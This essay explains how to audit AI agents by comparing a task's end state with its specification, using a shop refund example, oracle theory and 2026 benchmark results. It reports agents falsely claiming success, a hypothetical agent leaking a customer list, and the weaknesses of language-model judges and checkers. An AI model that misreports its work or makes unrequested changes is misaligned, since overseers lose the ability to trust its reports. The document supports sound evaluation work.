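# Auditing AI agents against the task's own specification: why it works and what it misses

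## Agents, end states and the idea of a test oracle

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to change software or data. Agents file documents, edit calendars, issue refunds and update customer records. To find out whether a task is done, the user can read the agent's self-report, which is its own account of what it did, or look at the databases, files and settings it worked on. The end state is what these contain when the agent stops. A separate program, the checker, can compare the end state with a specification, which declares what must be true when the task is done, and return pass or fail.

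An agent's self-report can differ from the end state. The flight-booking agent in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* may finish a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore separates the transcript of a run (the messages, tool calls and results) from its outcome (the final state of the environment). Similarly, to verify a refund, engineers at Salesforce, a vendor of business software, would inspect the billing system instead of rereading the chat. They would also check whether anything else changed that should not have. Anthropic calls the checker a "grader", while others call it a "verifier" or "evaluator".

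### A run as a passage from S0 to S1

A run is one attempt at a task. It begins in a start state, S0, and finishes in the end state, S1. In between, the agent sends requests to the software. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of 224 office tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, model the software as a function:

f : (r, S) → (S′, O)

The function takes a request r and the current state S, and returns an updated state S′ and an output O. The agent observes only r and O. For example, if the agent asks a shop's software to record a refund and receives the reply "OK", the refund record, if there is one, is in S′, which the agent doesn't observe. In a run of several requests, each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, and S1 is the last state.

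Pysklo and colleagues represent each service as a relational database, that is, a set of tables made of rows. Every request that changes anything then amounts to inserting a row, updating one or deleting one. They take a snapshot of the tables before the run and another after it, and compute the difference:

Δ = Diff(S0, S1)

Δ has three parts: the rows that are new in S1, the rows that have disappeared since S0, and the rows present in both states with altered contents. To match a row with its later self, the program uses the primary key, an identifier that picks out one row in a table. (Pysklo and colleagues write the first two parts as plain set differences between the tables. Over whole rows, that would count an edited row as an addition and a deletion as well as a modification, so the differences have to run over keys.)

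Δ is a record of the agent's work only if nobody else writes to the database during the run. In *Agent-Diff*, each run has its own isolated database, filled from a fixed template, so every run of a task starts from the same S0 and the difference at the end comes from the agent alone. Some differences are irrelevant to the task, such as an automatically generated identifier or the time of the last update. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company OpenAdapt.AI, defines a run's effect as the set of record changes it makes, leaving out such fields.

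Δ does not describe the route from S0 to S1. That is often convenient, because agents reach the same result in different ways. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business-workflow cases, each tested mainly by comparing the final database with a task-specific "golden state". An agent can look up records in an unusual order, or recover from a failed call, and still pass.

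### Test oracles and the oracle problem

Software testers faced the underlying problem long before AI agents existed. To test a program, they give it an input and observe the result, which someone or something must then judge correct or incorrect. Whoever or whatever makes that judgment is the test oracle. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a 1981 survey, which the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". He wrote that it could take many forms, including tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and even informal descriptions of requirements.

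Obtaining an oracle is often the hard part of testing. The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input is called the "oracle problem", and Barr, Harman and colleagues survey it at length in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). They note that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on ways to generate test inputs automatically, but an input does not come with its right answer. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to inspect the results, and testing can go only as fast as that person works.

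Elaine Weyuker studied an extreme version of the problem, in which people write a program to find an answer they don't already know. She and Davis proposed a "pseudo-oracle" for such cases, a second program that another team writes independently, so that a tester can compare the two outputs. Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the input.

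Barr and colleagues formally define a test oracle as a partial function D from sequences of test activities to true or false. A test activity is either a stimulus to the system or an observation of its response, and they define both terms broadly enough to include the contents of a database. An agent run fits this definition easily. The stimulus is the task together with S0, the observation is S1, and the value of D is the verdict. Because D is partial, it need not have a value for every run.

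Alongside D they define a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer. G is a conceptual device, and they concede that nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. Its use is to state what can go wrong with a real oracle. For a run a:

D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A checker that is not sound can accept a run whose outcome is wrong (a false pass), and one that is not complete can reject a run whose outcome is acceptable (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so the practical question is which of these errors a given checker makes, and how often.

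The survey covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and classifies oracles by the source of the knowledge about correct behaviour. The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which check a system against a formal specification. Another 245 concern derived oracles, which draw on some other artefact, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a relation that should hold between several executions. Implicit oracles (76 publications) use only general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault, so they apply to almost any program. The remaining 56 publications concern ways to reduce the effort of a person who must judge the behaviour because no automatic oracle is available.

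All four kinds of oracle have counterparts in the audit of an agent that issues refunds. A written statement of what the database tables must contain afterwards is a specified oracle, once a checker applies it. The tables that an earlier, trusted version of the agent produced on the same task could serve as a derived oracle. An unhandled database error would be evidence for an implicit oracle, and a clerk who checks the orders by hand is a human oracle. Auditing against the task's own specification uses a specified oracle, so it faces the three obstacles that Barr and colleagues list for that kind. Often no formal specification exists. When one does, it is an abstraction and may not capture behaviour that matters. Someone also has to translate between the specification's terms and the concrete data the system produces.

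Bolton objects to the emphasis on correctness in Howden's definition. He argues that a result is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that the oracle itself may be wrong or out of date. In one of his examples, a program returns the right output and passes its automated oracle, but also silently sends the user's password to a thief. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem during testing. Bolton argues as a practitioner and offers no measurements, but his argument describes an agent audit well. If the specification is right and the checker works, a fail shows that something is wrong with the run. A run that passes may still have problems the checker can't detect.

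### A refund task and the conditions on it

A small shop will serve as the example throughout. Its database has a table of orders, each with a customer, a delivery address, a price and a status, and a table of refunds, which is empty at the start. S0 contains three orders:

| Order | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $25 | paid |
| 102 | $40 | paid |
| 103 | $60 | paid |

The task is to refund order 102 in full. The specification has two clauses: order 102 has the status "refunded", and a $40 refund row exists for order 102. Benchmarks contain similar tasks. The retail cases in *One Success Isn't Reliability* include returns and refunds, and the possible errors include the wrong order, an ineligible refund and a duplicate support ticket. Anthropic gives an example of a customer-support task whose state check requires a refund with the status "processed" and a ticket with the status "resolved".

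Four terms from program specification describe what one can demand of a run. A precondition is a requirement on the start state, without which the task makes no sense:

P(S0): order 102 exists, its status is "paid", and it has no refund row

A postcondition states the effect that the task should have:

Q(S1): status(102) = refunded ∧ ∃ r ∈ refunds (r.order = 102 ∧ r.amount = $40)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there is at least one". In programming, an assertion is an expression that must be true at a certain point. Barr and colleagues trace the use of assertions to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write them and a separate tester to check them. A checker tests a postcondition with goal assertions, each of which tests that a requested change happened. The refund task needs two, one for each clause of its specification.

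The frame condition requires that everything the task did not ask to change stays as it was. Let M be the set of items that the task asks to change, in this case the status of order 102 and a single new refund row. Then:

for every item x outside M, S1(x) = S0(x)

An item absent from both states counts as equal in both. Abrich specifies that the frame condition also covers extra copies of a requested record, so a second copy can be an unrequested change. Writing down everything that must stay the same is an old difficulty that logicians call the frame problem. The refund task's specification does not state what must stay the same, because both of its clauses belong to the postcondition.

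An invariant is a rule that must hold in every run, whatever the task. It can apply to states or to recorded events:

I(S) for every state S in the run, or I(h) for the record h of the run's events

In the shop, one invariant might be that every refund row refers to an existing order. Barr and colleagues class invariants as partial oracles. A test that makes a program violate an invariant reveals incorrect behaviour, but a program can satisfy the invariant and still do the wrong thing. An agent that refunded order 101 instead of order 102 would still satisfy this rule.

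### Six runs

The six runs below start from the same S0. The last column gives Δ for the shop's database, excluding row identifiers and timestamps.

| Run | What the agent does | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Marks order 102 refunded and issues one $40 refund for it | Order 102: status from paid to refunded. One new refund row (order 102, $40) |
| B | Reports success and changes nothing | Empty |
| C | Marks order 102 refunded and issues the $40 refund twice | Order 102: status from paid to refunded. Two new refund rows (order 102, $40 each) |
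| D | Does what A does, and alters the delivery address on order 103 | As in A, and order 103: new delivery address |
| E | Does what A does, and sends the customer list to an outside address | As in A |
| F | Marks order 103 refunded by mistake, restores it to paid, then does what A does | As in A |

Run C has a common cause. Abrich notes that agents sometimes repeat a write when they cannot tell whether the first one took effect. A slow response from a payment service is enough to cause this. In run E, the agent reads the customer list and sends out a copy, which leaves the shop's records unchanged. In run F, the shop's software emails the customer of order 103 as soon as the order's status becomes "refunded". The agent then sets the status back to "paid", but the customer has already received the email.

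## Why the task's own specification can settle whether an agent succeeded

In run B of the refund task, the agent reports success, but the shop's tables are unchanged. An auditor who compares the tables with the specification will conclude that the agent failed, despite its report. Three premises justify that conclusion.

First, the task defines success as a condition on the end state. For the refund task, this is the postcondition Q, with its two clauses about order 102. Nobody can tell from a run alone whether it succeeded, because the same run may be right for one task and wrong for another. In *AgentHorizon*, a benchmark for language models that judge computer work, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) hid the instruction from one model and showed it recordings of people at work. The model called about 99% of the recordings successful, although more than half showed someone carrying out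 a different instruction from the one on file.

The second premise is that someone can read the end state without the agent's help. The checker queries the database itself, so it doesn't use the agent's messages. The third is that a program can evaluate the condition mechanically. Because the tables are finite, the checker can look up the status of order 102, then go through the refund rows until it finds one with the right order and amount or runs out of rows.

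It follows that the verdict depends on the end state and on nothing else about the run:

V = pass if Q(S1) is true, and fail otherwise

Two runs that end in the same final state S1 get the same verdict, even if one agent lied and the other was honest, or one reasoned well and the other stumbled on the answer. If the checker implements the success condition Q correctly, its verdict is true relative to the specification.

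Any of the premises can fail. Lù and colleagues point out that a logo may satisfy a request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel, which makes the condition hard to write. No simple database test can decide whether an email is polite. An auditor usually can't query a commercial website's database, and in that situation a checker should return neither a pass nor a fail. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe an evaluation library from their own company, Lexsi Labs, in which an oracle with no state to check returns "unknown". The second premise also holds only if the agent can't tamper with what the checker reads.

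### What a pass and a fail each prove

Let W stand for "the outcome is what the user wanted". The specification can relate to W in two ways:

Q is necessary for W if W ⇒ Q

Q is sufficient for W if Q ⇒ W

If an agent must meet the specification to succeed, then an agent that doesn't meet it has failed, so the audit won't reject a successful run. Meeting the specification proves success only if it is also sufficient for success, because otherwise the audit can pass a run that failed.

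In run B, order 102 still has the status "paid" and the refunds table is empty, so both clauses of Q are false. As long as the shop cannot refund an order without recording it in these two places, the agent did not refund order 102, even though it reported success. In run A, both clauses are true and the checker returns a pass. That pass establishes only that the two clauses are true. We know run A is correct because the full list of changes shows that the agent did nothing else.

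Q also had to be false at the start for the pass in run A to count in the agent's favour. If a clerk had already refunded order 102 that morning, the idle agent in run B would have passed too. The precondition P excludes that case.

Necessity is usually easier to establish than sufficiency, because an author can check the clauses one at a time, asking whether the user could be satisfied with an outcome in which that clause is false. A customer with no refund row has not had a refund, so a clause requiring that row is necessary, and adding more clauses of the same kind keeps the whole specification necessary. To establish sufficiency, the author has to be sure that no bad outcome satisfies all the clauses together, which means thinking of everything an agent might do wrong. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found the same limit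 in the scoring rubrics they wrote for web tasks at Microsoft, because people do not design rubrics to list every way a task can go wrong.

Still, many specifications include requirements that are not necessary for what the user wants. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a manual audit of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. The auditors reviewed every run the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Among the failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, two annotators found 37 and 35 false rejections and agreed on 34 of them. Often the script accepted only one solution where the task allowed several. In one case the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C, although the instruction was ambiguous. In this benchmark, a pass was therefore better evidence than a fail. Failing a necessary requirement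 still shows that the agent failed the task. But the user did not need the column to be at C, so failing that check was weak evidence of failure.

### Is the standard circular?

One objection is that all this is true by definition. If "success" means that Q holds, a checker that evaluates Q can't be wrong about success, and calling its verdict ground truth adds nothing.

The task's author defines success as Q, and no checker can show that this definition is a good one. But the definition does not determine whether Q holds in a particular end state. Someone has to look at the refunds table to find out whether it contains a row for order 102 after run B, and the result could have been different. The verdict is therefore a factual finding, though its truth is relative to the author's standard.

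It also matters that the standard exists before the run and that the agent does not write it. When Rosset and colleagues had a language model write its scoring criteria and apply them in a single call, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the run.

A verdict that is true only relative to the specification is still useful, because it narrows what people can disagree about. After run B, the shop and the agent's supplier can no longer dispute that the refund is in the table, though they may still dispute whether $40 was the right amount, since a specification can misstate what was wanted. They can settle that by reading two clauses, without studying any agent's behaviour, and the answer applies to every agent that attempts the task. Researchers who rely on such checks treat them as open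 to correction. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took many of their success labels from the scripts of existing benchmarks, then reviewed the runs by hand to correct misjudgements.

### How often agents claim a success they did not achieve

Believing the agent is the easiest alternative but an unreliable one, because the same system produced both the work and the self-report. An error in the work easily carries over into the report, even when the agent is honest. For example, the agent may have trusted an "OK" from the shop's software without looking at the table.

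In the position paper *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's statement that it is done should never count as completion. They want the surrounding software to refuse a submission until the run contains checkable evidence, such as test results or file changes. They collected 31 uncontested cases in which an agent or model reported success but the outcome was broken, partial, invented or harmful. Because they searched specifically for such cases, the collection can't show how common they are. Some cases, such as the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, are also false statements about the world and involve no task with an end state to check.

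The most direct source on how often false success occurs is *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a single-author paper accepted at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. False success means that the agent reports completion but the end state shows that the task was not done. The larger of the paper's two data sets came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program plays the customer and a run succeeds if the final state matches the task's specification. The data set contains 9,876 runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

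Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a claim of completion, and wording such as "unable to process" or an offer to transfer the customer marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into an ambiguous group. The result was 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels on a sample of 200 failures, none of them from the ambiguous group, agreed with the phrase search in 91.5% of cases. (The mismatch can also run the other way, when an agent declines a request and makes the change anyway.)

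| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failures. False successes make up about 6% of all runs, so a company that reads only the agents' closing messages would be misled in a minority of cases. But agents would admit fewer than half of the airline or retail failures in those messages.

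The telecom figure differs from the other two. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the state, whereas in telecom the simulated customer also has access to it and can check what the agent has done. Agents may make fewer false claims when a second party can verify them. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the other two in further ways.

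False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read that model's reasoning and found mostly explanations of why the action should have worked, rather than checks of the state.

The second data set doesn't need the phrase search. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, and separate tests then examine the databases. The status field is part of the end state, but it is a self-report, so checking it would be no better than checking the closing message. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail" and dropped two that write "success" whenever they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with a declared status, 1,425 (75.8%) declared success. The models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder)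 date from 2023 and 2024, so this rate is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. It also leaves out 1,042 runs by the same two designs that stopped without declaring a status. If all of those failed, false successes would be about 49% of the failures.

In both data sets, the benchmark's own check determines whether an agent succeeded. Where the specification was too strict, an agent's truthful report of an acceptable result would count as a false success. Advani does not estimate how often this happened.

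### What a language-model judge has to go on

The other common alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the task was done. Many teams use one because it doesn't need a specification written for each task. Its accuracy depends first on the information it is given. If two runs produce the same record but different end states, a judge that reads only the record cannot tell them apart.

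Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk by inserting faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, because its input was the same as for the correct runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 correct runs.

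Advani's judges had more to read and still did badly. Advani gave five models a set of 295 tau2-bench runs under five different prompts and turned each answer into a score s for how likely the run was to be a false success. The measure of performance was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success F gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success T, with ties counted as half:

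AUROC = Pr(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ Pr(s(F) = s(T))

Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result from any judge under any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, so even this judge would put about 36 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. When three of the judges also received the task's specification, including the list of expected actions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored about 0.53.

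Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. They gave more credit to agents that falsely claimed success than to agents that admitted failure, although neither had done the task. On AppWorld there was no closing message to mislead them, only a list of calls to the software, and the best judge reached 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues instead that on the related τ-bench, success depends on the final database state, so the transcript doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. The paper's test is weak evidence because it used one small judge with one prompt, and that judge flagged 97% of runs as failures, including all 64 successes. I think Advani is closer to the truth where a judge has both the tool calls and the list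 of expected actions, because a careful reader could compare the two.

Advani's better-performing detector, a simple classifier based on word statistics, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. Because it learned from the state check's labels, it extends such checks to new runs but can't replace them. When it flags a tenth of the runs, it catches 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags are false alarms.

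*OpenComputer* (2026), which presents a set of software environments with built-in checkers, compares the two methods directly. Human annotators labelled completed runs of 120 tasks. The hard-coded checker, which reads the exact state of the application, agreed with them on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge agreed with them on 95. The researchers were testing their own checker, but the gap is large, plausibly because much of the relevant state never appears on a screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "invisible state change" among the reasons why judges reject good runs, for instance when an agent has deleted a database item and no screenshot shows it. Judges also make the opposite error, accepting a screen that merely resembles the right one.

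Most of Advani's judges were at least a year old when the paper appeared, and newer ones do better. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2. It writes criteria from the task, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and separately checks for side effects that nobody asked for. Of the runs that human annotators called failures, it accepted 1% in one set of 140 runs and 8% in another set of 106. WebVoyager's older judge accepted 45% and 60%. The 8% is the better guide because Rosset and colleagues developed their system on the first set. Its strictness also leads it to reject about 31% of the runs that the annotators called successful. All the runs came from one small web agent, whose failures may be easier to spot than those of a stronger one. Even so, the system is a counterexample to the claim that judges can't detect false success, and it works on public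 websites, where a state check is often impossible.

The *AgentHorizon* results, from October 2026, are mixed. Lù and colleagues had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair yields runs that look complete but do not satisfy the instruction. The benchmark has 1,373 items. The judges saw screenshots and action logs but not the application's state. On the harder items, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 71.8% of the valid runs and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, an average of 80.9%.

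In 232 of the invalid items, the person achieved the goal but also did something unrequested that caused cost, risk or exposure. In one example, an update went to a company's all-staff channel by mistake, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and named the problem as a bad side effect in 24.1% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.3%, and two Gemma models in none. By contrast, GPT-5.5 correctly named the problem in 77.7% of the runs that missed their main objective.

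A judge that rejected a harmful run but classified the problem as a misunderstanding still scored zero, so these low figures do not mean that the judges accepted most of the harmful runs. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 30 of the 301 invalid runs on the harder items. Of those 301 runs, 107 had bad side effects, and even if all 30 accepted runs were among them, GPT-5.5 rejected at least 72% of the 107. It often rejected these runs but seldom identified the problem as an unrequested action, which is a serious weakness if someone has to repair the damage.

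Judges improve when they can inspect the state themselves. Shi and colleagues restored the final environment of each run in *AJ-Bench* and let the judge query it with tools. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that were successful with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. F1 rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain was smallest on the Postgres database tasks, at about 2 and 6 points, even though a script can verify their outcomes directly from the state.

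## How an independent checker reaches its verdict, and how the checker can corrupt it

To audit the refund task, a checker must determine what the shop's database contained before the agent started, what it contained afterwards, and which differences matter. It does this in a fixed sequence of steps, and a mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict even when the specification is right.

### From reset to verdict

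The audit begins when a program resets the shop by loading a fresh copy of its database, so that the run starts from S0 and the precondition P holds. Nobody can reset a live shop, which is one reason to work on replicas, as Pysklo and colleagues do. They sent identical requests to each replica and to the real service, then compared the structure of the responses, such as field types and status codes. This comparison doesn't show that a replica and the real service change their data in the same way.

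Next, the checker takes a snapshot of S0, storing either the tables themselves or only their hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any length. Equal inputs always give the same hash and different inputs almost never do, so comparing two hashes shows whether the data changed, but not what changed. A snapshot also covers only what its designer included. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of coding agents, hashes the Python files in a workspace before and after each action. This method can't detect a change to any other kind of file, or a temporary write that the agent undoes within the same action.

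After the agent stops working on the task, the checker has to inspect the state before anything else changes it. Dreadnode's *Verification*, a manual page for a commercial platform where agents attempt security tasks, places the check after the agent has finished and before the platform cleans up. In *OpenComputer*, the test program first tries to save any open work, since an edit that exists only in an application's memory would not appear in the file, so an agent that did not save its work can still pass.

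The checker inspects the end state independently of the agent. *OpenComputer* has a separate inspection program for each of its 33 desktop applications. Each program uses the most reliable channel available, such as a browser's debugging interface or the database where an application stores its settings. Dreadnode's platform has two isolated machines, called sandboxes. One holds the agent's tools and files, and the other holds the target server. If the task is to change that server, the check runs on the server's side and has no access to the agent's files.

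Before comparing anything, the checker drops fields that naturally vary between runs, such as timestamps and generated identifiers. This step is essential with hashes, because a single differing character in the input changes the whole hash. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which concerns training logs in reinforcement learning, warns that equivalent runs get different hashes if the hash also covers bookkeeping fields, and its remedy is to leave those fields out. In *Before the First Edit?*, three outputs agreed once the researchers normalised a file path that changed from run to run.

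The list of dropped fields should be short and explicit. *Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026) describes a good model from outside agent research, a program that checks which entries in Pfam, a database of protein families, have changed between two releases. The program drops only the lines that hold build dates, build commands and comments, and hashes everything else, so a family whose curated threshold has moved still counts as changed. In the shop, the checker can safely ignore the time of a refund, but in a calendar task it has to compare the time of a meeting, because that is what the user asked for. If another table refers to a refund by its ID number, deleting the number could hide a link to the wrong refund, so the checker has to rename it consistently in both tables.

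Finally, the checker evaluates the specification and returns pass, fail or "cannot tell". It returns "cannot tell" when it could not obtain the evidence, for instance because its database connection timed out. Not every system has this third verdict. On Dreadnode's platform, a missing or unreadable file counts as a fail. That is right if the agent was supposed to produce the file and didn't, but the agent also fails if a faulty disk made the file unreadable.

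Undecided runs affect the score that a benchmark can report. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, summarises a method by Gao and Zhou, who label each completed run as a pass, a fail or unknown according to the stored evidence. With P passes and U unknowns among N runs, they report an interval:

P/N ≤ success rate ≤ (P + U)/N

If 60 of 100 runs pass, 30 fail and 10 are unknown, the success rate lies between 60% and 70%. Gao and Zhou examined 300 run records from the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Only one record lacked evidence about the end state, but the recorded actions conflicted with the benchmark's verdict in 24.

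### Assertions over fields, or a replayed reference solution

The author of a task can declare its end state as a set of assertions over fields, like the two for the refund task. Tasks in *OpenComputer* have 6.9 such checks on average. An agent's score is the fraction of checks that pass, and the agent succeeds only if all of them do. Assertions don't constrain anything the author doesn't care about, and a failed assertion identifies what is missing.

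Alternatively, the author can write down a correct way to do the task and let the checker work out the end state from it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) contrasts the two approaches in a comparison of benchmarks. AppWorld runs unit tests on the state, including tests for unintended changes, whereas tau-bench compares the final database with an annotated goal. tau-bench (also written τ-bench) is the customer-service benchmark from which tau2-bench developed. Each of its tasks comes with a reference solution, which is a sequence of tool calls that accomplishes what the customer wants. The benchmark's reward function, the code that returns the verdict, works in three steps:

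1. It computes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
2. It reloads the start database and executes the reference solution on it.
3. It computes a hash of the result and compares the two.

Let S* be the state that the reference solution produces from S0, h the hash function, and N the removal of fields that vary by nature. In general form, the verdict is then:

V = pass if h(N(S1)) = h(N(S*)), and fail otherwise

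Only the final state counts, so the agent need not follow the steps of the reference solution. For some tasks, tau-bench also requires certain strings in the agent's replies, such as a total that the customer asked for. The reply is part of the work in these tasks, so the checker searches it for the required strings but ignores any claim of success.

tau-bench's code shows that the comparison covers data unrelated to the task, although descriptions of the benchmark differ on this. The hash covers every table in the database, so an unrequested change to any record makes the two hashes differ. In the shop, a checker of this kind would fail run C for its second refund row and run D for the altered address on order 103, although nobody had written an assertion about either. Runs E and F would pass because they leave the tables in the same state as run A.

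This coverage makes the comparison strict. If the refund form has a free-text field for the reason, the checker wrongly rejects an agent that writes "wrong size" where the reference solution has "size was wrong", unless the author excludes that field. A hash mismatch also doesn't show its cause, so finding out what went wrong requires comparing the tables. And the checker can obtain S* only by carrying out the task itself, so it has to write to a database.

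### What independence requires

A checker is independent if only the agent's work can affect its verdict and the checker cannot affect that work. It has to run its own queries, without access to the agent's account of events or the ability to alter the state, and the evidence has to survive until grading. A script that looks up two fields takes no input from the agent's account, but if the checker is a language model, somebody has to control what goes into its input. Two systems from 2026 control that input in different ways.

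*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Salesforce that works mainly through code. When the agent declares that it has finished, a separate language model, the "finish gate", inspects the machine. The gate is given the task's wording and can access the files and applications, but it isn't given the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It has to find the item the task names, and may not accept evidence from a side file the agent created. In one run, the agent had imported a calendar of 14 events, and the downloads folder held a complete copy. The gate checked the calendar's own store, found only eight events and sent the agent back to work. The agent gets up to three such rounds. Yang and colleagues block the gate's file editor to prevent changes, but the gate keeps a command shell, which can usually write files too.

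The system ran on the 108 desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The benchmark's grading found 29 complete successes. The gate ultimately passed 28 of them, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect runs that reached it. Complete successes made up 28% of the runs the gate examined and 29% of the runs it passed, so a pass was almost no evidence of success. The gate was more useful as a prompt to try again. Without it, the rate of complete success fell from 26.9% to 23.1%.

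The gate failed so often because it had no expected values to compare with. It could detect a missing file or an unsaved edit, but it could check a figure only by deriving it again from the same sources, which it tended to misread in the same way as the agent. Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the wrongly accepted runs to defects that a structural check could have caught. A checker that hasn't seen the agent's account of its work can therefore still repeat the agent's mistakes. A specification written beforehand can help prevent this, and Yang and colleagues accept that hard-coded checkers like those in *OpenComputer* are better at judging values, though each task then needs its own checker.

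*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Alibaba, divides a long task among three roles. A manager defines one subtask at a time with its acceptance criteria, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result. Unlike the finish gate, the auditor receives the executor's report. It may use the report to find the relevant files but must base its conclusions on what it finds in them. It never sees the executor's reasoning or the full record of the executor's actions. The executor could still mislead the auditor through the report. By default, one language model plays all three roles, so the auditor may also share the executor's misreadings.

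Ma and colleagues enforce the ban on writing more thoroughly. Software outside the auditor monitors the workspace during the inspection. If it detects a change, it records an integrity violation, and the manager may not use that audit to mark anything as complete. The auditor also rates each subtask as complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately rates the integrity of the work as clean, suspect or violation. A finished subtask with a suspect file therefore doesn't count as done.

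The same precaution works for any checker. In *Before the First Edit?*, the test program takes snapshots of the workspace before and after it consults a planning model and checks that they are equal. Dreadnode's manual advises users to write scripts that check state without creating it and that give the same result when run twice. This is harder than it sounds. An example script in the same manual logs in to a website to test a security hole, which may well leave a new session on the server.

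The evidence also has to remain intact after the run. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes a log in which each record contains a hash of the one before, so altering a record breaks the chain. If someone cuts off the end of the log, however, the remaining records still form a valid chain. A separate record of the final state reveals the loss, but if it is stored beside the log, an attacker can rewrite both.

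A check result can also become outdated when the state it describes changes. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of outdated results on code repair in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, a workshop paper from Alibaba. They asked a language model to revise each of 27 correct programs five times, starting from the original each time, with the option to leave it unchanged. The model broke 4 of the 135 copies when given test results for the current program, and 34 when given a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. Gao and colleagues propose storing each test result with a hash of the code and a hash of the tests, and rejecting the result if the code has since changed. A verdict on the refund task could likewise be stored with one label identifying S1 and another identifying the version of the specification.

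### A reward function that overwrote the agent's work

Checkers, like other programs, contain bugs. *OpenComputer* ran an agent on 450 easy calibration tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the paper traces 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checkers. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On the 120 human-labelled tasks mentioned earlier, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

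Chen, a sole author who declares no funding or competing interests, found a different kind of bug in tau-bench. The reward function runs its three steps on the same database that holds the agent's work. In step 2, it discards the agent's end state, reloads the start state and replays the reference solution. Its verdict is still correct because it hashed the agent's end state in step 1, but it never restores that state, so the database contains S* from then on.

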